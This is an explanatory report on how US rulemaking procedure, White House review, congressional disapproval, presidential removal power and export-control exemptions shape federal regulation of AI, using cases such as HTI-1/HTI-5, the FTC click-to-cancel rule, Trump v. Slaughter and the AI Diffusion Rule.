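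Failing to answer one objection properly can get a rule suspended, as *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written a plan to stop 23 states from sending ozone pollution into their neighbors. It chose the required controls by comparing their costs and benefits across all 23. Commenters asked whether the same controls would still make sense if some states dropped out. Lower courts then put the agency's related decisions on hold in a dozen states, which took those states out of the plan. The Supreme Court, again five to four, suspended the plan while the lawsuit continued, because the agency had probably not given the commenters a reasoned answer. In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly, and argued that the agency's method did not depend on the number of states.

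A rule on frontier models could be challenged in a similar way. Suppose an agency chose a computation threshold because it expected the rule to apply to five large companies, and a commenter pointed out that more efficient training methods would soon let smaller laboratories build equally capable models below the threshold. The agency could keep the threshold, but it would have to explain why that still made sense.

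An agency can meet this test without being certain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Court upheld a nuclear regulator's uncertain assumption about long-term waste storage, and wrote that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), it added that the APA generally does not require agencies to conduct their own studies. An AI regulator would therefore not have to prove that a dangerous capability will appear, but it would need to describe what the evidence supports and what remains uncertain, and explain how both led to its choice.

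### HTI-1: labels for predictive algorithms in health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, used this procedure to write one of the few binding federal rules aimed directly at predictive algorithms. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), is known in the field as HTI-1.

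The power came from two statutes. In the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress authorized a voluntary certification program for health records software and told the Secretary to adopt further criteria "as necessary". In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it required the Secretary to set, through notice and comment, conditions that developers must keep meeting to stay certified. Although the program is voluntary, a vendor that wants to sell to hospitals has a strong reason to seek certification. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains.

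HTI-1 covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions about care, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the definition did not depend on the tool's purpose or risk. A developer that supplied such a tool with its certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available, including who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed, and whether anyone had tested it for fairness. ONC and others call this information an AI model card. The developer also had to analyze and reduce the tool's risks, including risks to safety and privacy, and publish a summary of how it did so.

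| Stage | HTI-1, which created the model card | HTI-5, which removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal in the Federal Register | April 18, 2023 | December 29, 2025 |
| Comments closed | June 20, 2023 | February 27, 2026 |
| Final rule in the Federal Register | January 9, 2024 | October 28, 2026 |
| Effective date in the published rule | February 8, 2024, with the AI requirements applying from January 1, 2025 | December 28, 2026, with a few parts following on January 1, 2027 |

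ONC narrowed the AI requirements after reading the comments. It dropped a proposal that the software should clearly indicate when information about another company's algorithm was missing. Under the final rule, a records vendor had to provide full descriptions and manage risks only for tools it supplied as part of its own product. A hospital that added an algorithm from elsewhere could record the same details itself, but the vendor did not have to find them. This left a sizeable gap, although it is hard to see how a vendor could have described a model it had not built and could not inspect.

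In the final rule, ONC also added a continuing duty to review the source attributes and risk management practices and to update them when necessary. ONC explained that, after considering the comments and the narrower scope, it had concluded that it needed this duty to carry out its proposals fully. A vendor could have challenged the addition under the logical outgrowth test. ONC would have had a good answer, since a company that reads a proposal requiring it to give users accurate information about a model should expect to have to keep that information accurate.

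ONC estimated that the whole rule would cost $437 million in its first year and have an average annual benefit of $1.0 billion. These totals include many changes unrelated to AI, so they are little help in judging whether the model card was worth its cost.

### HTI-5: removing the model card

ONC described the AI requirements as aligned with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 but based them on the two statutes. The model card requirement, which had applied for less than three weeks, therefore stayed in force when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Removing it would take a new rulemaking.

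ONC, which by then also had the title of Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, made that rulemaking public eleven months later, when it released the proposal on December 22, 2025, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC proposed to eliminate 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one on decision support. In the final rule, ONC removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). It also postponed decisions on its proposed changes to the information blocking rules, which stop companies and hospitals from obstructing access to health data.

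On AI, though, ONC removed everything it had proposed to remove: the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, confirms the effective date of December 28, 2026. The model card is therefore still legally required in early December, about three weeks before the removal takes effect.

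Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, in the proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, so it is not comparable with the annual benefit that ONC claimed for HTI-1.

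A large majority of the people who commented on the model card opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had misjudged who reads it. They said the card was mainly for hospital staff, rather than doctors treating patients, because those staff decide which tools to buy and later check whether they work as promised.

This is a strong comment, and the kind an agency has to answer. HTI-1 had required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so low use at the bedside does not show that the label failed. The requirement had also applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it. Anyone challenging the repeal could combine this point with *State Farm* and ask why ONC did not keep the information for hospitals' purchasing and safety teams while relieving vendors of the rest.

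ONC is still more likely to win such a case, in part because *Fox* allows an agency to change its policy. The statute also lets the Secretary decide which criteria are necessary, and hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts. Large hospital systems may well get it. But small rural hospitals have less bargaining power, and many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review, so some hospitals will know less about the software they use.

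### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC can lose an otherwise sound rule by missing one of the extra steps that Congress imposed on it. This happened to its click-to-cancel rule, which would have required companies to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up.

The missing step was a preliminary regulatory analysis, in which the FTC describes the alternatives to its proposal and their likely costs and benefits. Manatt's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC’s Recently Amended Negative Option Rule* explains that the FTC Act requires this analysis when the commission amends a rule and estimates the annual effect on the economy at $100 million or more. The FTC left it out when it proposed the subscription rule in 2023 because its estimate was below that figure.

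At the informal hearing that the FTC's special procedure allows, the presiding judge found the estimate "clearly unrealistically low", according to Mayer Brown (2025). The commission believed that about 106,000 businesses sold such subscriptions, so an average cost of roughly $940 each would bring the total to $100 million. A few days of work by a lawyer and a web developer could easily cost each business more than that. The FTC acknowledged the judge's finding but did not then publish the preliminary analysis. It included an analysis with the final rule, which it adopted by three votes to two in October 2024.

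In *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit vacated the FTC's whole negative option rule on July 8, 2025, less than a week before companies had to comply with its main requirements. The FTC had published no analysis of the rule until it issued the final version, so businesses had no chance to comment on alternatives or on the agency's view of costs, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Negative Option Rule for Procedural Violations* (2025) explains. The judges called the procedural failures "fatal" but wrote that they did not endorse deceptive subscription practices.

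Politics does not explain the loss. Andrew Ferguson had voted against the rule as a commissioner, but the FTC still "vigorously defended" it in court after he became chairman, according to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Hears Challenges to FTC Negative Option Rule*.

An FTC rule on AI could easily run into the same problem. Early estimates of what it costs to test a model or redesign a chatbot are little better than guesses, and the costs to a few very large developers could alone exceed $100 million. A cautious commission would do the full analysis even if its first estimate were below that amount, since a few months of extra work would be a much smaller setback than losing the rule.

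### Who comments, and what difference it makes

The procedure is open to everyone, but companies use it most. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Industry sent more than 80 percent of the comments, and public interest groups commented on only about half the rules. The imbalance was even greater before the proposals came out, when industry had frequent informal contact with the agency and public interest groups had almost none.

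Studies disagree on how much business comments influence final rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and nearly 1,700 comments. It recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Only business comments had a measurable influence, which grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. An earlier study of 11 rules, Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), also found heavy business participation, but no undue business influence. It found that agencies listened most to commenters who supported their proposals.

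Neither result applies directly to AI. Yackee and Yackee chose routine rules that attracted few comments, whereas a rule on frontier models would attract attention from newspapers, members of Congress and several well-funded advocacy groups. Influence also doesn't prove that an agency gave in to pressure, because a company ought to have influence when it points out that a test cannot measure what the agency wants to measure.

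HTI-5 fits both accounts to some extent. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health records software, welcomed the final rule, noting that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and had not gone ahead with some proposals it had objected to. On the model card, ONC overrode most commenters. The association had also raised concerns about parts of a deregulatory proposal, so the vendors did not simply want less regulation. The association's satisfaction with the final rule does not show that its comments produced it.

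The imbalance of knowledge is greater for frontier models than for health software or air pollution. An outside chemist can measure what comes out of a smokestack, but only a model's developer knows everything that went into a training run, what its unreleased models can do and which safety tests it chose not to run. Comments are voluntary, so a company can describe a rule's costs in detail and leave out an embarrassing test result.

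The process still brings in knowledge that developers lack or would not volunteer. Hospital staff knew better than ONC's certified developers how they used model cards. In an AI rulemaking, if one company claims that a safeguard is impossible, a rival that already uses it might say so. Security researchers can explain how someone would evade a test. The agency has to answer such points in public, so it cannot quietly accept the industry's account when there is evidence against it.

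Another argument for notice and comment is legitimacy. Unelected officials write regulations, and the process gives people who must live with a rule the right to object and get a reasoned answer. The HTI-5 comments show that this right is modest, because the agency can proceed even if a large majority of commenters oppose its plan. Even so, the process produces a record that judges can test and later officials can reopen, which a private meeting between a company and an agency does not.

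An agency that needs information held inside an AI company therefore can't rely on a comment period alone. Congress can give it the power to demand test results, as the Defense Production Act arguably does already, so that it can check what companies tell it. If the agency then relied on those results for a rule, it would have to decide how much of them to publish, which is the disclosure issue raised in *American Radio Relay League*. A court might accept a summary that gives the test method and the range of scores but withholds the prompts that produced dangerous answers, though no court has yet ruled on such a summary for a frontier model.

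## White House review, congressional disapproval and control of agency heads

An agency's rule must pass political checks as well as legal ones. The agency has to send important drafts to the White House before publishing them, and Congress can cancel a rule after it is final. The President can also dismiss the agency's leaders, which affects how they respond to all other White House requests.

### Review before publication

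Presidents have used the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) to review agencies' draft rules since 1981. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also oversees agencies' spending. President Clinton set the current terms of this review in 1993 in *Executive Order 12866*, which every President since has kept, with amendments.

Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to submit any "significant regulatory action" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, conflict with another agency's work, change the budget for benefits or grants, or raise "novel legal or policy issues". Almost any binding rule on frontier models would raise novel issues, so it would go to OIRA even if it cost very little. The order exempts most rules on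 military and foreign affairs, but not those on exports of non-defense goods.

With the draft, the agency sends an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule reaches the $100 million mark, the agency must quantify both as far as feasible and compare the rule with alternatives. Unless a statute requires otherwise, the agency should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits. The order also directs agencies to regulate only if the benefits "justify" the costs, but it allows for benefits that are hard to quantify. A rule can therefore pass even if its costs exceed its benefits in dollars, as the rear-camera rule did.

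OIRA has 90 days to review a proposed or final rule, and the director of OMB can add 30 days once. The agency's head can also ask for an extension, and the order sets no limit on that extension. Reviews have often been much shorter. According to OMB, the 712 rules agencies submitted in 2003 took an average of 53 days. Many rules go through review twice, as a proposal and again as a final rule, according to OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings*.

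OIRA can clear a draft as it stands, clear it after changes, or return it with a written explanation. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists the first outcome as "consistent without change". The agency may also withdraw a draft that looks unlikely to clear. If OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the President or Vice President decides. The agency normally cannot publish until OIRA finishes its review or the review period expires.

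The White House can therefore change a proposal before the public sees it. Afterwards, the agency must identify the changes that OIRA suggested. Anyone can ask to meet OIRA during a review, but the meeting lasts 30 minutes and the officials mostly listen. OIRA publishes the names of those who attend. The agency need not consider a point raised only in a meeting, but a developer may still find it worthwhile to attend because OIRA can hold up the rule.

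### Cost-benefit analysis for a rare disaster

Cost-benefit analysis works best when the harm is frequent enough to count. NHTSA could count the deaths in reversing accidents and estimate how many backup cameras would prevent. An agency trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has no such count, because the catastrophe has not happened.

Suppose a rule would cost developers $300 million a year and is meant to prevent an AI-assisted attack that would do $500 billion of damage. The agency believes the rule would halve the chance of such an attack in any given year. The expected annual benefit is half the original chance multiplied by $500 billion.

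| Assumed chance of an attack each year without the rule | Expected benefit per year | Result after the $300 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.5 billion | Gain of $2.2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $250 million | Loss of $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 million | Loss of $275 million |

Every row shows the same rule with a different assumed chance. The rule breaks even at a chance of 0.12 percent a year, or about 1 in 830.

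Five years without an attack are almost no evidence of which row is right. If the annual chance of an attack were 1 in 100, the probability of getting through five years without one would still be 95 percent. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 99.95 percent.

Estimates of the rule's costs can be just as speculative. If each year's new models bring $100 billion in annual benefits and the required tests delay them by two weeks, the delay would cost about $3.8 billion a year. That would be enough for the rule's costs to exceed its benefits even at a chance of 1 in 100. Developers would surely make this argument, and the agency would have little hard data to answer it.

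An agency could avoid the problem by publishing the break-even point instead of a single estimate. OMB's 2003 guidance, which the administration restored in 2025 in place of a Biden-era revision, suggests this when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit. The Department of Homeland Security has used the method for rules against terrorism. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether the chance of an attack plausibly exceeds 1 in 830, and expert forecasts or test results might help.

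They could still reasonably disagree, and the choice would partly depend on how worried the White House already was. Nobody could sue to enforce the executive order itself, because it creates no rights against the government. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the rule in a statute, as it did for the rear visibility rule.

### Ten rules out for each new one

Executive Order 14192, from January 2025, required agencies to remove ten existing regulations for each new one. It also required the total added cost of new regulations to be "significantly less than zero", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion*. Guidance counts both when agencies issue it and when they remove it, according to the White House's *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts*.

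The administration reported that it had far exceeded the target. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* counted 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulatory actions, a ratio of 129 to 1, and put the savings at $211.8 billion. Only 218 of the deregulatory actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and the ratio using only those was 43 to 1.

Outsiders questioned how much the administration had deregulated more than whether it had. The ratio is hard to check because the administration counts items that never appeared in the Federal Register, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The Forum, a center-right research group, estimated savings of $129.7 billion for calendar year 2025, though it thought differences in dates and exemptions could probably explain the gap with the official figure. The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026)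 attributes most of its total to two actions. The official figure is also not an annual saving, because agencies normally count savings over an unlimited future, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. The plan for 2026 is larger, with estimated savings of $1.5 trillion, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*.

The main difficulty for AI rules is that this budget includes costs but not benefits. A $300 million rule that prevented billions in damage would need the same offsets as a $300 million rule that achieved nothing. NHTSA and the FDA have decades of old requirements they could repeal as offsets, but a new AI office would have none and would need savings from elsewhere. The order exempts rules on national security functions, so officials who wanted an AI rule would have a strong incentive to present it as one. The order also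 cannot override a statute that requires a rule.

Removing rules has also become faster. An October 2025 memo from OIRA cut the maximum review time for a deregulatory action from 120 days to 28, or to 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The center's director, Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, worried about the loss of analytical rigor and coordination.

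### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can overturn a regulation by passing an ordinary law, but a minority in the Senate can usually block such a law. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a faster route. An agency must send each final rule to both houses and to Congress's audit office before the rule takes effect. A "major" rule, which generally means one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, must normally wait 60 days. HTI-5, the rule that removes the AI model card, fits this pattern, taking effect 61 days after publication.

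Members of Congress then have about 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution disapproving the rule. In the Senate, 30 members can force the resolution out of committee after 20 days. Senate debate is limited to ten hours and nobody can filibuster, so a simple majority is enough. The President can veto the resolution, and usually would if the rule came from the same administration, so the Act matters most just after a change of President.

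A look-back provision strengthens Congress's power to disapprove rules after an election. If an agency submits a rule during roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session, Congress gets a new period to disapprove it in the next session. The new Congress can therefore usually disapprove rules submitted since about August of the election year.

President Trump signed 22 resolutions under the Congressional Review Act to overturn late Biden-era rules, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a group that favors deregulation. Only 20 had become law in the Act's earlier history. One of the 2025 resolutions ended a rule that limited overdraft fees at large banks. Others revoked federal permission for California to set stricter vehicle emission standards, although Congress's audit office had concluded that the permissions were not rules under the Act. Members of Congress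 also used the Act against federal land management plans, which Congress had never overturned this way, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

Disapproval has a longer effect than an ordinary repeal because the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law that allows it. The Act does not define the phrase, and courts have said little about it, so a cautious agency may avoid the whole subject for years.

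In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on reporting by AI developers. If it had rushed out a final rule before President Biden left office, the new Congress could have disapproved it within months. Any similar reporting rule from a later administration might then have been barred as "substantially the same". Because the department never issued a final rule, later administrations do not face that obstacle.

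The Act applies to repeals too. The Congress that meets in January 2027 should be able to vote on HTI-5, and disapproving it would restore the model card. But President Trump would have to sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

### Executive Order 14215 and the commissions

Until 2025, independent commissions such as the FTC did not have to send their rules to OIRA. President Trump changed this on February 18, 2025, with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

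Besides adding a review, the order lets OMB stop a commission from spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. Commission chairs must consult the White House regularly about their policies. Every employee must follow the President's and the Attorney General's reading of the law, including when writing regulations. If the FTC thought that an old statute gave it power over AI developers and the Attorney General disagreed, the FTC could not rely on its own reading in a rule.

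A commissioner legally protected from dismissal might have tested these instructions by refusing to follow them, but that protection was already in dispute. In March 2025 the President dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

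### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case about the same commission. The Court upheld the commissioners' protection from removal, reasoning that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and involved no executive power. Congress designed many later agencies on that basis.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the theory and overruled the case. He wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be free to dismiss officials who use it on the President's behalf. An agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, as the FTC does when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house or sues companies in court.

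The decision continued a trend. In the article *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, published shortly before the ruling, Wildermuth (2026) counted five cases since 2010 in which the Court had ruled on how officials are appointed or removed. The Court had found the arrangement unconstitutional in four of them.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court ruled narrowly, on the ground that the administration had not let the governor argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court also did not decide whether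 judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court are protected from removal.

This rules out one popular idea for AI oversight, a powerful commission that the President cannot control. If a commission can license models, write binding rules or fine developers, the President can almost certainly dismiss its members at will, even if Congress gives them fixed terms. The Federal Reserve's exception would not cover such a commission, because it rests on a tradition dating back to the first national banks.

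A weaker body might keep some protection. The Court noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress do its own work. A board that tested models with developers' consent and reported to Congress might qualify, but its claim to protection would be weaker if it could order a company to hand over a model. But in her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that the decision would probably bring under the President's control.

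The Congressional Research Service describes other ways for Congress to limit the President's influence. Congress could require a minimum number of a commission's members to be present, or more than a bare majority to approve an action. On a commission split three to two between the parties, requiring four votes would let the minority block an action. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees.

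These devices can stop a President from misusing an AI commission, but they can't make it act. A President who wanted no oversight could dismiss enough members to leave the commission unable to vote. That is a serious weakness in an overseer that might have to respond to a dangerous model within days. Whichever overseer Congress chooses in the 2026 bills, it can reduce the problem by writing duties and deadlines into the statute. Courts can enforce these no matter who runs the agency.

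### Whether the President should control an AI regulator

The main argument for presidential control is accountability, because voters can vote out a President or the President's party but cannot remove a commissioner. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame". He also doubted that independence had kept politics out of agencies, since commissioners who are free of the President tend to depend more on Congress.

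The history of *Humphrey's Executor* supports his doubt. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch recalled that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the case, was a former congressman with links to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. Humphrey seems to have owed the job more to party loyalty than to expertise.

Coordination is another reason for presidential control of agencies. The FDA, NHTSA, the FTC and the Commerce Department could each write rules that affect the same AI model, and two of them might define a frontier model differently or require nearly identical tests. But OIRA can catch these problems by reading draft rules, so coordination alone does not require letting the president dismiss commissioners at will.

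Sotomayor defended independence on the grounds that long terms let commissioners learn a difficult subject, and that companies make plans expecting some decisions not to change with every election. If commissioners have no protection from dismissal, a President can get around a requirement for party balance by firing the other party's members, as happened at the FTC. AI developers could find it hard to plan if each new administration replaced everyone who set the testing standards.

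Favoritism is also a risk. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, predicts "greater unchecked power for the President". Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared part of this concern. He wrote that a company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, but the President can now direct several agencies against it. Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take power back, because a President would veto the bill.

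This objection is particularly strong for licensing AI models, because each decision could be worth billions of dollars to a company or its rival. A reporting rule that applies equally to every developer gives a President much less opportunity to reward friends.

The right amount of presidential control may also depend on the decision. An elected President has a good claim to decide how much risk the country should accept from AI, because that is a question of values. But whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a factual question, and the answer should not change with an election. Congress could require career scientists to publish their test results, while leaving the response to an official who answers to the President. Those scientists may have less job security than they used to, however. As Gorsuch noted, a 2026 regulation made tens of thousands more government positions,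 including some at the commissions, eligible for a category without the usual protection against dismissal.

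## Rules made without prior public comment

Notice and comment gives people months of warning and a chance to object. An agency can skip it if a rule fits one of the exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), or if Congress has exempted the subject. Congress exempted export control, the area where the federal government has made most of its binding AI policy.

### The exceptions and the test for each

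The APA's exceptions are in section 553. The agency first decides whether one applies, but people harmed by the rule can usually ask a court to overturn that decision.

| Exception | What it covers | What a court asks |
|---|---|---|
| Military or foreign affairs | Rules that involve either function of the government | Does the rule directly involve that function? Some courts also ask whether public comment would damage foreign relations |
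| Management and money | Agency personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts | Does the rule clearly and directly concern one of these? |
| Interpretive rules | Explanations of existing law | Would the duty exist without the rule? |
| Policy statements | How an agency plans to use its discretion | Are officials still free to decide otherwise? |
| Procedural rules | How an agency organizes itself and handles cases | Does the rule substantially change the rights or interests of outsiders? |
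| Good cause | Any rule for which comment is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" | Is there a real emergency, or is the rule trivial or one the agency has no choice about? |

The Justice Department relied on two of these exceptions in February 2026, when it changed how the Board of Immigration Appeals handles deportation appeals. It claimed that the change was procedural and that it involved foreign affairs. As Hart-Curran and Kranz explain, a federal district court in Washington rejected both arguments for parts of the rule. The procedural argument failed because many people would have lost their appeals as a matter of course, which is a substantive effect on people outside the department. The court also noted that the department's foreign affairs argument would cover essentially any immigration rule. It vacated those parts, and the government has appealed. An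 agency could make a similar foreign affairs claim about almost any rule on frontier models, since countries compete to build them, but a court that followed this decision would want a closer connection between the rule and foreign affairs.

The exception for grants has drawn less scrutiny. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed regulations that barred recipients of federal money from practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The department took no comments before or after, because the regulations concerned federal funding. Hart-Curran and Kranz say the repeal arguably falls outside the exception because it changed what counts as discrimination. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA and ONC, had voluntarily taken comments on rules about grants and benefits since 1971. It ended that policy in March 2025.

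An agency cannot avoid taking public comments just by calling a rule a policy statement. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the FDA had set a limit on aflatoxin, a poison from mold, in corn and said the limit only guided its enforcement. The federal appeals court in Washington found that the FDA treated the limit as binding, so it should have taken comments. The same would apply to a regulator that published a "recommended" limit on an AI model's dangerous capabilities, then acted against every developer who exceeded it.

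In an AI emergency, an agency would most likely use the good cause exception. The agency must state its reasons in the rule, and courts accept them reluctantly. A government manual from 1947 gives the example of an air accident that shows a new safety rule is needed immediately. A newly discovered way to make a widely used AI model attack power grids would be comparable, but a general worry that officials had discussed for years would not be. Courts have also refused to treat an approaching deadline as an emergency. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the agency had issued a rule without prior comment that let a manufacturer pay penalties and keep selling engines that failed a pollution standard. The court struck down the rule because one company's business trouble was not an emergency.

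### Interim final, direct final and immediately final rules

An agency that skips the proposal can choose among several forms. An interim final rule usually takes effect at once. The agency invites comments afterwards, and is then supposed to answer them and issue a permanent version. A direct final rule takes effect some time after the agency publishes it, unless someone objects, in which case the agency withdraws it and starts again with an ordinary proposal. This form suits minor corrections. An immediately final rule takes effect without any comment period. Agencies have traditionally used this form when they had no choice to make, for example to delete a regulation that Congress had just disapproved.

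Interim rules can last a long time. According to Hart-Curran and Kranz, Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum found in 2020 that agencies had never finalized about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s.

Rules made without prior public comment are particularly useful for postponing a duty. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed a deadline for larger state and local governments to make their websites and apps accessible to disabled people. The department published it on April 20, four days before the deadline, which was too late to change the date through an ordinary proposal.

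Challengers can find it hard to get a court to rule on whether an agency was allowed to skip public comment. In July 2025, the EPA used an interim final rule to delay pollution requirements for steel mills, then took comments and issued a permanent rule in December. The appeals court in Washington dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026. Even if the EPA had lacked good cause, the judges wrote, they "could provide no meaningful relief" after the permanent rule. An agency that quickly replaces an interim rule with a permanent one may therefore never have to defend its decision to skip comments. In this case, the mills had the benefit of the delay from the start.

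Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that agencies issued about 31 percent of their final rules without notice and comment from January 20 to July 31, 2025, as Hart-Curran and Kranz report. The share was higher from 2003 to 2010, when agencies published no proposal for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules, according to a 2012 report by Congress's audit office. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but the overall percentage is weak evidence that agencies are skipping public comment more often than before.

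Since February 2025, the White House has told agencies to find regulations that are unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to repeal them without public comment. Its unusual legal theory is that comments are "unnecessary" when a rule is illegal. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that an agency with a new reading of a statute usually still has to decide what should replace the old rule, and that comments could inform that decision. Few agencies have relied on the theory so far.

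### Why export control is different

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the President can require a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The President acts mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. These controls affect AI because developers need advanced chips to train large models, and American companies design most of those chips. The bureau issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 as an interim final rule. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it published directly as a final rule, changed its policy on license applications.

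The bureau does not need good cause to skip prior public comment. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), most of the APA does not apply to work under the 2018 statute. The exemption covers the definitions in section 551, the notice-and-comment procedure and formal hearing requirements in sections 553 to 559, and judicial review in sections 701 to 706. Congress made two exceptions, both for penalties, so the bureau must still offer a company a hearing before it imposes a fine. The exemption also does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, although the 2018 statute keeps license applications confidential.

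Instead of giving public notice, the President must tell one committee in each house of Congress about proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons. An earlier export statute contained the same exemption from public notice, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* also stated Congress's intent that the department propose new controls for public comment "to the extent practicable". Congress left that clause out of the 2018 section on procedure.

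A company can still sue, but on much narrower grounds. It can argue that the bureau plainly exceeded the statute, but this argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the bureau's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labor. The appeals court in Washington confirmed that the company could not sue under the APA. It also refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown an obvious violation of the statute.

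A company can also challenge the rule on constitutional grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and revived a professor's challenge to export controls on encryption. It is harder to say whether the First Amendment also protects a model's weights, because people write source code partly to communicate with each other, while training produces weights that nobody can read in the same way. Finally, a company can break the rule and raise its objections when the government tries to punish it, but few would take that risk.

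None of these routes lets a company argue simply that the bureau overlooked important evidence or ignored a good objection. NHTSA lost the *State Farm* case over that kind of argument.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration used this freedom on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office, when it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The interim final rule was effective from January 13, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, the day comments closed. Some security requirements for facilities that store model weights were to apply from January 2026. The bureau said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

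The rule required a license to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a first tier of 18 allies, such as Australia and the United Kingdom, which would have faced almost no restriction. Most other countries were in a second tier, which limited how many chips they could receive. Those limits could rise if chip providers met strict security and reporting requirements. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under tighter controls.

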